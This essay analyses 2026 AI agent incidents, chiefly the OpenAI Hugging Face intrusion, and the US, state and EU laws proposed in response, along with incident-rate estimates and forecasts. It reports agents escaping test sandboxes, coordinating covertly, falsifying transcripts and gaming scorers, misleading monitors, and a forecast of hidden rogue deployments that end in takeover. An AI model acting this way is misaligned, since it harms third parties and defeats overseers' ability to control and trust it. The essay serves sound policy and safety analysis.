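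That pattern fits the coding-agent incidents better than the Hugging Face intrusion. After the PocketOS deletion and the loss of 48,218 files, many people online blamed the user, who had been supervising the agent much like the human in a shared-control car. OpenAI has not named the staff who were on call during the Hugging Face intrusion, so the public knew of no such person, which may be one reason so much of the coverage was about the agents. If OpenAI's separate review names somebody, this research suggests that the public could quickly focus on that person and overlook the managers.

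The experiment most relevant to systemic accounts is about road crashes. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Tara Goddard and colleagues gave 999 people one of three versions of a news story about a car hitting a pedestrian. One focused on the pedestrian, another on the driver, and a third added context, such as other crashes in the area. Focusing on the driver moved blame from the pedestrian to the driver. Adding context led readers to put more blame on other factors, including the road itself, and increased support for changing the road.

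The equivalent for AI would be a report that sets the Hugging Face intrusion beside the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. It is hard to guess whether this would have the same effect. People who read about several crashes on one street will probably think about the street, but people who read about several rogue agents could conclude either that AI companies test carelessly or that AI models are dangerous, which would lead to different remedies. A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving people versions of the same AI story with and without the other incidents.

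None of these four experiments tested investigators or AI researchers. Specialists who have read both August reports know far more about this case than students learned from a paragraph about a candle, and most of them had opinions about AI long before Patel wrote his essay, so his verbs probably changed few of their minds. But knowing the facts may not protect them completely, since the wording still affected people who had watched the video of the halftime show. Most of the public and many politicians are more like the people in the experiments. They will read at most a few paragraphs about the intrusion, and whoever writes those paragraphs decides whether to mention 27 June.

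## How explanations of cause appear in proposed laws

Members of Congress often choose remedies for AI incidents after reading short accounts of them, and by December 2026 they had proposed several laws. A remedy works only if it addresses a real cause. Requiring an off switch helps if the danger is a model that nobody can stop, and auditing a company's procedures helps if the danger lies in how the company runs its tests. Bills rarely state the assumed cause, so readers have to infer it from what the bill would require companies to do.

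### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill mainly responds to a model-focused account, in which a model does something its developer did not intend and somebody must stop it.

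That remedy fits the Hugging Face intrusion poorly, because OpenAI could already stop its agents. On 27 June, its on-call staff advised that there was no need to, and OpenAI stopped them on 19 July. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests faster, and a law might have made it build one sooner, but in June nobody had decided to stop the agents.

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the intrusion as one of two recent incidents whose problems the bill addresses. The bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days, but only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test, so the bill probably would not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion.

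A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI had lost control of the environment. But the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would rely on that phrase.

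The bill may also not cover the model that did most of the damage. The bill's duties seem to apply only to technology that a company offers to others and that earns at least $500 million a year, and OpenAI had never sold that research model.

The mismatch arises partly because the draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters must have had other dangers in mind. They had a sensible reason to exclude tests, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour and might do so less if they had to report every success. But the exclusion also covers some of the behaviour that supporters cited as evidence for the bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, pointed to models that had tried to disable their oversight "in controlled testing". Congress could fix much of this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside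 the test environment.

### What companies must report

Moran had already drafted a better definition in his *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The text, dated 23 June, covers attempts by a model to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access. It exempts such behaviour only if an evaluation designed to provoke it was its sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour did not suggest that the model would act similarly in production. OpenAI designed its test to make agents attack practice targets, not its own network or another company, so the exemption probably would not apply.

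This bill also covers near misses, cases where only luck or somebody else's action prevented a serious risk to the public. One example might be the UK AI Security Institute's test, during which a maintainer refused malicious code. A company would have to report within seven days and include any "causal or contextual information" it had, such as a software weakness or a failed safeguard. A decision by staff to let a run continue would fit only under the general wording, so a company could easily leave it out.

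Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Its July text required companies to report loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if it happened during a test or harmed no one. That would cover the Hugging Face intrusion on any ordinary reading, although the bill did not define "loss of control". The company had to give the date, explain why the incident qualified and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The regulator could add questions about causes but did not have to.

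If the reporting period had started on 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due by 30 June under the July FRONTIER Act and by 4 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act, both before the tests resumed. The Kill Switch Act, if it had applied, would have given OpenAI until 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's servers. But these periods start only once a company realises, or reasonably believes, that it has had an incident. The on-call staff who thought the June run could continue might not have thought there was anything to report, so the start of even a short reporting period would have depended on the same judgment that failed.

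Some reporting duties are already law. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, outside an evaluation designed to provoke deception. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the actual-harm requirement as a difference between these state laws and a federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

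Both states ask for a short description of an incident and why it qualifies for reporting, but not for its causes. Neither state's law exempts internal testing as a whole, but OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it owed no report under either for the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody was hurt. Some agents falsified their transcripts, but their stated aim was to fool the scorer, and it is debatable whether that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

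Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems already on the European market, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act exempts most research and testing before release. Another article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but as in Article 73, "serious" means actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property.

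Article 73 does more than the American laws to make companies look for causes. After reporting an incident, a company must investigate it, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But a company has to report an incident only if the system led to the harm, at least indirectly. A company convinced that an incident was "user error", as Amazon was after the Kiro outage, might argue that it had nothing to report.

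| Measure | Deadline for reporting | Covers a failure in internal testing? | Asks for causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | 15 days | Only with actual harm or serious deception of the developer | No |
| RAISE Act (law) | 72 hours | Much as in California | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (law) | 15 days, less for the gravest cases | Generally not before release | Yes, the company must investigate |
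| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | Probably not | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Yes, with a narrow exception | Yes, if known |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | 72 hours | Yes, if the developer loses control | Only if the regulator adds the question |

### The December bills

By early December, Congress had three broader proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found the same basic structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ in how they would do this, and each method fits some causes better than others.

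The SAFE AI Act would make companies meet government safety standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. Standards could address several causes of the Hugging Face intrusion, such as the shared credential and the missing monitors, but only if they cover how a company runs its tests, because a standard for the finished model would come too late. The July FRONTIER Act was unusually good on this point because it directed outside verifiers to assess a company's governance and risk monitoring. It also gave them access to the company's staff, so a verifier could have asked who at OpenAI was able to stop a run.

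The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which mainly guards against dangerous models reaching customers. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion never reached them. The SAFE AI Act would also have the government test models before a company used them internally, which is closer to where the harm began. But testing has to be done safely too, and both the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular failed to do that. Rules for evaluators therefore need to cover their own sandboxes.

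Unlike the other two bills, which rely on independent verification organisations, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. This provision is the most likely to have changed what happened after the early warnings, because an evaluator who worked at OpenAI every day might have heard about the agents' message board in May and told someone outside the teams running the tests. It would work only if staff had to tell the evaluators about incidents, since an evaluator employed only to test models might never hear about an alert on a Saturday.

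The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Depending on how Congress writes it, Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving whether the model, the sandbox or an employee was most at fault. The developer would then have a reason to fix whichever cause was cheapest. It would also have a new reason to call a model's action intended, or to blame a user's instructions, so explanations like Amazon's would become more useful in court.

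Limits on the pace of development address a more distant cause, that models may improve faster than anyone checks them. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The 2026 incidents offer some support for this explanation, because the UK institute's policy on internet access and Anthropic's checks on training tasks both fell behind. But both problems have narrower remedies, such as limiting how fast a company adds new training tasks, and there is no public evidence that a release deadline led OpenAI to resume its tests on 7 July.

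According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have few of the measures meant to address why it became dangerous.

### Amodei's plan and "regulatory capture"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar mixture in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. He wants laws to require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies, and to let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He called for a slowdown in September but does not want a general pause.

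In September, Anthropic attributed its own incidents partly to how it trained its models, so outside tests and power over training are fairly natural responses. Evaluators inside the company might also have noticed the open internet connection sooner. The waiting period is less relevant to these incidents because none involved a model building its successor.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for a regulator serving the industry it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because established companies can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor cannot, and a regulator short of experts would probably hire many of them from the companies it regulates. Companies could also push for rules that address causes they have already dealt with. Anthropic, for instance, had begun to require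 verified isolation in its hacking tests before Amodei published his plan, so it would have to change little to comply with a rule about isolation.

The bills' thresholds weaken the argument about new competitors. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is $500 million in revenue, and the July FRONTIER Act would have required an outside verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A waiting period would probably also hold back the leading companies most. The concern about who writes the rules is harder to answer, and some of Sacks's opponents share it. In a September letter to the Senate, which Consumer Reports and Public Citizen also signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. These groups fear that companies will write weak rules for themselves, and conclude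 that the government needs more power. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to watch who drafts the rules, but not to reject rules altogether.

### How far the incidents influenced the bills

The incidents changed what politicians said. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that OpenAI's containment failure "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. On 6 August, Lieu told CNBC that models were already hacking other companies and that Congress should pass his bill that year, as his office reported in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

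These explanations had less influence on the text of the July bills. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as the core of a discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. The bill's final text is stamped 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, which left time for small changes but hardly for a new design. Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed government testing, and he then said the incident was "precisely why" it was needed, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A new incident can fairly support an older proposal, but only if the proposal would have helped, and Warner's proposal was for tests before public release.

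The later bills are more plausibly responses to the incidents. In September, Schiff cited "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) and praised the idea of independent monitors inside companies. He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". These statements show that the incidents helped motivate the bills, but not that the incidents led to any particular provision.

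The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds directly to a July statement by AI company employees, which asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed the statement.

None of the three December bills, which came after the incidents, would override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, according to its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would also have overridden state AI laws. The incidents may have made the change in the December bills politically easier, but so may other events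 of the autumn. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a widely shared resignation from Anthropic over existential risk and Amodei's first call to slow down. They also report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, so public alarm was not enough to pass a law.

### The case for a federal investigator

Even a good reporting law would leave companies to explain their own failures. Senators Blumenthal and Blunt Rochester asked many of the right questions in their inquiries into OpenAI and Meta, respectively, but companies do not have to answer letters from members of Congress, as House members found when they asked Anthropic about its network logs. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories similarly wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies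 will allow them to".

The two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body, which could find out who approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July. METR and Redwood Research had no agreement to ask that question. The body could also examine several companies at once, which would have helped with Irregular's tests because each developer saw only its own records.

Two bills, the Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, would let a government department issue subpoenas and conduct investigations. After ordering a shutdown, the Homeland Security secretary could also inspect the company, which would have to preserve the model's weights and records. Preserving them would make it easier to rerun the model and test what caused its behaviour.

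Neither bill requires the government to explain what caused an incident. The secretary would tell Congress why the department ordered a shutdown and what the company had to do, but would not have to say what caused the failure. Under the July FRONTIER Act, Congress would have received anonymous, aggregated information about incidents once a year, starting in 2028. A regulator could fine companies over incidents under these bills without the public learning anything about their causes.

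An investigator like the NTSB would have to publish its findings and could not punish anyone. It should also be separate from the regulator, which might otherwise have to investigate itself. If the Commerce Department approved a model under the MONITOR Act and that model then broke into a company, the approval might be one of the causes, as the NRC's licensing reviews were at Three Mile Island.

### Expertise, secrecy and candour

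Few people know how to investigate an AI agent, and most of them work for AI companies or depend on good relations with them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan for approving models, warned that the approval rule would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It also said that, with roughly five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. That reasoning applies even more strongly to investigations, because a small team could concentrate on the few worst incidents each year and bring in specialists as needed. The team would have to publish early findings, because a company might replace its models several times in the 20 months that the NTSB took to investigate the Tempe crash.

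Secrecy is partly justified, since a full report could reveal a flaw that others have not yet repaired or show competitors how a model was trained. The July FRONTIER Act offered a sensible compromise. Companies could have redacted such details from what they published, but they would have had to justify each redaction and give the regulator the full version. The Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act go much further and exempt what companies submit from freedom of information laws. There is already a similar problem in the executive branch, which reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for advanced models in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what theory of cause, if any, the framework is based on.

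The hardest goals to reconcile are encouraging companies to be candid and holding them liable. A company that expects a lawsuit will say as little as possible about its mistakes, but if admitting them brings immunity, the people it harmed may get nothing. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a company's report against it in court, and governments could not use the information to regulate it or bring an enforcement action, with exceptions for preventing serious risks and enforcing the reporting law itself. The company would still be liable if someone proved the case from other evidence. Hugging Face might have been able to do that with its own logs, but a victim with poorer records might not have known whom to sue.

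The ban on using reports for regulation seems too broad. Regulators changed every DC-10 after the Paris crash because investigators had shown them what was wrong with the door. If an AI company's report revealed a similar weakness, the regulator might have to show that it posed a serious risk before acting. The less protective Kill Switch Act lets the government consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine, which gives a company some reason to be honest without shielding it from the consequences.

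The AI Incident Reporting Act protects only the company that files the report, not an engineer or contractor named in it, although Reason's argument for leniency was about people like these. A company could therefore write "misconfiguration by a contractor" at little legal risk to itself, while the contractor might be held responsible. A better version would protect anyone who gives an honest account and require the causes to be published without their names.

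## What each explanation implies for forecasts

A law against AI break-ins is more useful if break-ins are going to become common, and whether people expect that depends heavily on what they think caused the ones in 2026. People who blame an open internet connection expect few repeats once testers close it, while those who blame the models expect more break-ins as models improve.

Forecasts about AI incidents often mix up what models can do, what they tend to do, and how often incidents will happen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, keeps similar questions apart by sorting the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. A model can have the skill to break into a company but no tendency to do it, or have both and never get the opportunity.

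| Main cause | What models can do | What they tend to do | How often incidents will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error, such as a contractor's wrong setting | Hardly matters, since basic skills were enough | Hardly matters, since testers had told the models to attack something | Falls as soon as testers correct the settings |
| The model's behaviour | Matters a great deal, since a skilled model can find its own way out | Stays the same until training changes it | Rises with skill and use unless training improves |
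| The organisation and its conditions | Depends partly on how much computing power and freedom the company allows | Depends on the company's training tasks and release decisions | Falls only if staff act on warnings and keep looking for new weaknesses |

### Two very different rates for Claude

In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six, or about 4 in 100,000, in which it had broken into real systems. In September Anthropic reported a simulated replication that used a hacking task with no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent.

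The rate for Mythos 5 in the replication is almost 20,000 times the rate in the July review. Both can be right, because they measure different parts of the same calculation:

*chance of an incident in a run = chance that a path is open × chance that the model uses an open path*

The July figure estimates the left-hand side. The replication estimates only the last term, and only for runs in which the model is stuck. The two estimates are consistent only if "a path is open" means that the model can reach something it shouldn't and has a reason to try. Most of the 141,006 runs probably lacked at least one of these, though Anthropic has not published how many.

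The table illustrates the calculation with invented path rates, using the replication rates for the last term. It gives the expected number of harmful runs per 100,000.

| How often a path is open | Mythos 5 (82%) | Mythos 5.1 (33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Every run | 82,000 | 33,000 |

Correcting nine out of ten wrong settings cuts the expected number of incidents by 90 percent, whichever model is running. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 cuts it by about 60 percent. On these numbers, fixing the settings is the better choice for someone who can do only one. But as the bottom row shows, the model is still as dangerous as before whenever a path is open, and if the path is always open, fixing settings does nothing.

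The UK AI Security Institute's test is a check on that bottom row because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, which is high but far below 82 percent. The comparison is rough because the two counts define harm differently, but it suggests that the replication rate is too high to use as a forecast even for a hacking test with an open connection.

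The July rate is also unreliable. Four of the six runs were of the same test and hit the same company, so it would be fair to count three separate events, or about 2 in 100,000. Including the January break-in and the wider search of about 481 million transcripts gives seven harmful runs, or roughly 1.5 in 100 million. That is almost 3,000 times lower than the July rate for all six runs, though Claude's behaviour had not changed, because most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Anyone who quotes an incident rate for AI agents should say what counts as an incident and which transcripts are included.

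### Why neither rate is a forecast for ordinary use

Anthropic thinks customers are unlikely to see this behaviour from Claude, because they aren't telling it to carry out a cyberattack. The replication also exaggerates the behaviour, because the simulation is run by an automated auditor, another AI model that tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often the simulated conditions, such as an impossible task, arise in real work.

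Customers also have safeguards that the tests lacked. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A check in Claude Code, which screens each action before the agent takes it, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. The calculation for ordinary use must therefore include a third term, the chance that the safeguards fail.

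Multiplying three small failure probabilities gives the chance of all three failures happening together only if they are independent. Anthropic found a case where they weren't. The biased reasoning that led Mythos 5 to continue also misled one of the company's monitors, which would have flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions.

There is also reason to expect worse from ordinary use than from tests, because an agent doing office work or programming usually needs the kind of connection that is open by mistake in a test. The path out is then open nearly all the time, and preventing an incident depends on the model and the safeguards, as it did at PocketOS. Anthropic ran a second simulation with ordinary software and data engineering jobs that the model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, so the behavior also occurs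 outside hacking exercises.

A deeper weakness of the calculation is that it assumes open paths exist only because people leave them open, whereas the agents at OpenAI created their own. Greater skill therefore raises the first term as well as the harm done afterwards, so a company that has corrected every known setting cannot assume that the first term is close to zero. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will look harder for holes.

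### The July trend, tested again

Anthropic's July post contained a small forecast. Of the three models involved, only the most recent had recognised a real target and stopped unprompted. The company wrote that this was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need to do more testing. This caution was justified, because in later reruns from the point where the model had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

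Anthropic also reran the same situation with other models. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14 percent of reruns and Mythos 5 in under 1 percent. None of the others, including Opus 5, ever did. These models were continuing a transcript they hadn't written, which may have made them less likely to stop. Even so, stopping at that point was unusual for every Claude model, new or old.

The simulations are a better test of the trend because each model starts from the beginning. The models appear in Anthropic's order, roughly from older to newer.

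| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newest models are, as the company says, a substantial improvement on Mythos 5. But in the hacking task they did no better than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, and probably a little worse. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and part of the improvement since then is a return to normal. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models.

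Except for Mythos 5, the sandbox column looks much more like the trend Anthropic hoped for in July. One possible reason is that this column counts attempts, whereas some of the harmful actions in the hacking task take skill to complete. A newer model could be less willing than an older one to take harmful actions and still do more damage, because more of its attempts succeed. If that is what happened, only the sandbox column mainly measures tendencies.

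Nobody has settled why the newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' ability to detect that they are being evaluated. This matters a lot for forecasts because improvements from better training should carry over to real work, while good behaviour that depends on detecting a test might not.

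The replication may instead overstate the risk, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they had said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved well on the real internet. However, Mythos 5 attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that they were simulated, so the replication's result is reassuring only if newer models are good at telling real systems from simulated ones.

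Tendencies also don't automatically improve as models advance. On Anthropic's scale for biased reasoning, where higher is worse, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and the later Mythos 5 about 4. Anthropic's choice of training tasks probably contributed to Mythos 5's problems, so forecasting the next model's tendencies partly means forecasting what its developer will decide under pressure, as one would expect from a systemic account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, even a smooth trend across past models would be a poor guide to the next one.

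### What the Hugging Face intrusion shows about ability

OpenAI's agents found software flaws that nobody had reported and took over servers at a company with its own security staff. This is strong evidence of what such models can do, but weaker evidence of what a customer's agent could do in normal use, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards, started tens of thousands of agents and let some of them run for days.

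The agents extended even their generous computing limits by working together. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the message board handed its accumulated work to a fresh agent with more computing budget when its own was running out. A test of one agent working alone would have missed this. Forecasts depend partly on what agents can do as a group, but developers mostly test them individually. Anthropic is now adapting its tests to cover several agents at once and runs of thousands of turns.

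These conditions make the intrusion closer to an estimate of the upper limit than of the average. But upper limits become ordinary over time as computing gets cheaper. The main model was also not unusually large, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale that month.

According to Anthropic's July post, the Claude models that carried out the break-ins used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. Harming a poorly defended organisation therefore takes little skill, so a forecast of incidents that counts only the most capable models will be too low.

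Cheating makes ability harder to measure. ExploitGym is supposed to measure how well a model exploits the intended weakness in each program, but a score obtained with the general trick described in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is almost no evidence of that skill. Since an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, a model that didn't cheat could score at most about 60 to 70 percent. A score well above that would be a sign of cheating.

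The score can also understate what the models are able to do. Some agents submitted early so that others could learn how the scorer reacted, which would lower the average score. A stricter scorer that failed every cheat would give a zero to an agent that had just broken into a company. A developer relying on the score could therefore overestimate its models at the intended task and miss what they had done instead. OpenAI ran these tests partly to find out how dangerous its models were, and the most informative result was in the logs.

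### Forecasts made after the attack

Cotra, speaking only for herself, made the starkest forecast. She compared the Hugging Face attack with the known reward hacks of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit the tests of its own code. Relative to those, she wrote, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which would start with a takeover of the AI company. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside the company. She expects leading agents to be capable of this within about six months, by the end of February 2027.

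Cotra said in reasoning she added on 30 August that a hidden group could draw in newer, more capable models and weaken the company's security and monitoring. As staff handed more work to AI agents, the group could come to control how the next models were built, and by then governments and armies might depend on those models. She also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because the July agents were trying to fool a scorer and could have hidden much better from people if they had tried.

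On the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the post, one reader considered ways a takeover could happen, such as biological weapons or a robot coup, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's deadline applied only to the first step, the hidden group. A third suggested the simpler explanation that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their task, and that messages and concealment helped them do so. A fourth asked why OpenAI hadn't unplugged the machine.

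Cotra says that "50% of the way" is only how it feels, and the figure is hard to assess because there is no scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. Her six-month forecast is much better because it has a date and concerns ability. It also follows an earlier forecast by METR that has held up reasonably well. Before the attack, METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it very robust. It expected robustness to increase substantially within months. By July, OpenAI's agents had rebuilt their message board after the company shut the first one down.

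Her argument is weakest where it moves from what agents can do to what they tend to do. She assumes that agents' ambition and deceptiveness will jump again, but one jump doesn't establish a trend. Since August OpenAI has promised to change its training, and the newest Claude models try to leave their sandboxes less often. Neither rules out another jump, but a company could prevent one if it keeps finding and removing the rewards for cheating.

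In METR's October review of Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the company that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

AI companies are working to remove the protection that limited ability provides, so on METR's reasoning the risk will rise unless training and safeguards improve at least as fast as ability does. METR's later review of a different section of the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

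Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He expects much worse incidents if that continues. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. The British test is some evidence for that, since a careful maintainer refused Mythos 5's malicious code.

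### The case that better engineering will be enough

Other people expect competent engineering to shrink the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, who thinks basic practices could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, is in this group. Anthropic took a milder form of this view in July, expressing "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and continued alignment work could overcome this type of risk. Their best evidence is that each known incident involved an ordinary weakness, such as an open connection or a shared credential. Companies have removed many of these weaknesses.

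This is a good forecast for the next year of hacking tests. It is less convincing for agents in general, because an agent whose job is to use the internet can't be isolated from it. The engineers' case also depends on companies finding weaknesses faster than their agents do. OpenAI failed to do that between 5 and 8 July, though it had not yet tried very hard.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that if the main need is "operational excellence" and caring about safety, Anthropic can probably make the operational fixes required. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. By September, Anthropic held something like both views. It thought current training could probably deal with the specific failures of the summer, but called the robust alignment of extremely powerful future models an unsolved problem. Ethan Perez, who leads its alignment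 team, wrote in a reply quoted by Platformer that "No lab has a robust solution" to what the industry is facing.

A forecast of trouble doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. Platformer noted that some investors dismissed talk of a slowdown as regulatory capture even though they expected AI to cause power cuts and uncontrolled swarms.

### Normal accidents or high reliability

Perrow's theory predicts more serious accidents, however careful the companies are, if AI testing is both complex and tightly coupled. OpenAI's test setup was complex in his sense, because agents that were supposed to work alone used a software download service to communicate with each other. Whether it was tightly coupled is harder to judge, because the agents moved within hours once they were inside Hugging Face, but people had had time to step in, as they had at Three Mile Island.

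In the 1980s, sociologists and political scientists at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, gave the best-known reply to this pessimism. They studied organisations that do dangerous, complicated work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited constant training, backups for people and machines, taking small errors seriously, and letting whoever is closest to a problem make the decision. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the flight deck can stop a landing.

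OpenAI's on-call staff may have had no such authority on 27 June, and the company is now clarifying who has it. The Berkeley group's view implies that this is one of the most valuable changes OpenAI could make, and that accidents should become rarer if staff use that authority. A follower of Perrow would expect more from changes that separate the parts of the system, such as giving each run its own credential. Leveson and her colleagues think the reply is weaker than it seems, because engineers deliberately keep air traffic control loosely coupled, for example by dividing the sky into sectors.

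Carriers and control towers also had decades to practise with equipment that changed slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a team that has learned how one model misbehaves may soon be watching another. That makes high reliability harder to achieve, but it doesn't confirm Perrow's theory, which gives no accident rate and would be consistent with a single accident in twenty years. The two views differ on what should happen after a repair. If incidents come mostly from carelessness, they should become rarer as companies learn to act on small warnings. If they come from the system's complexity, even careful companies should keep having incidents that arise in ways nobody had anticipated.
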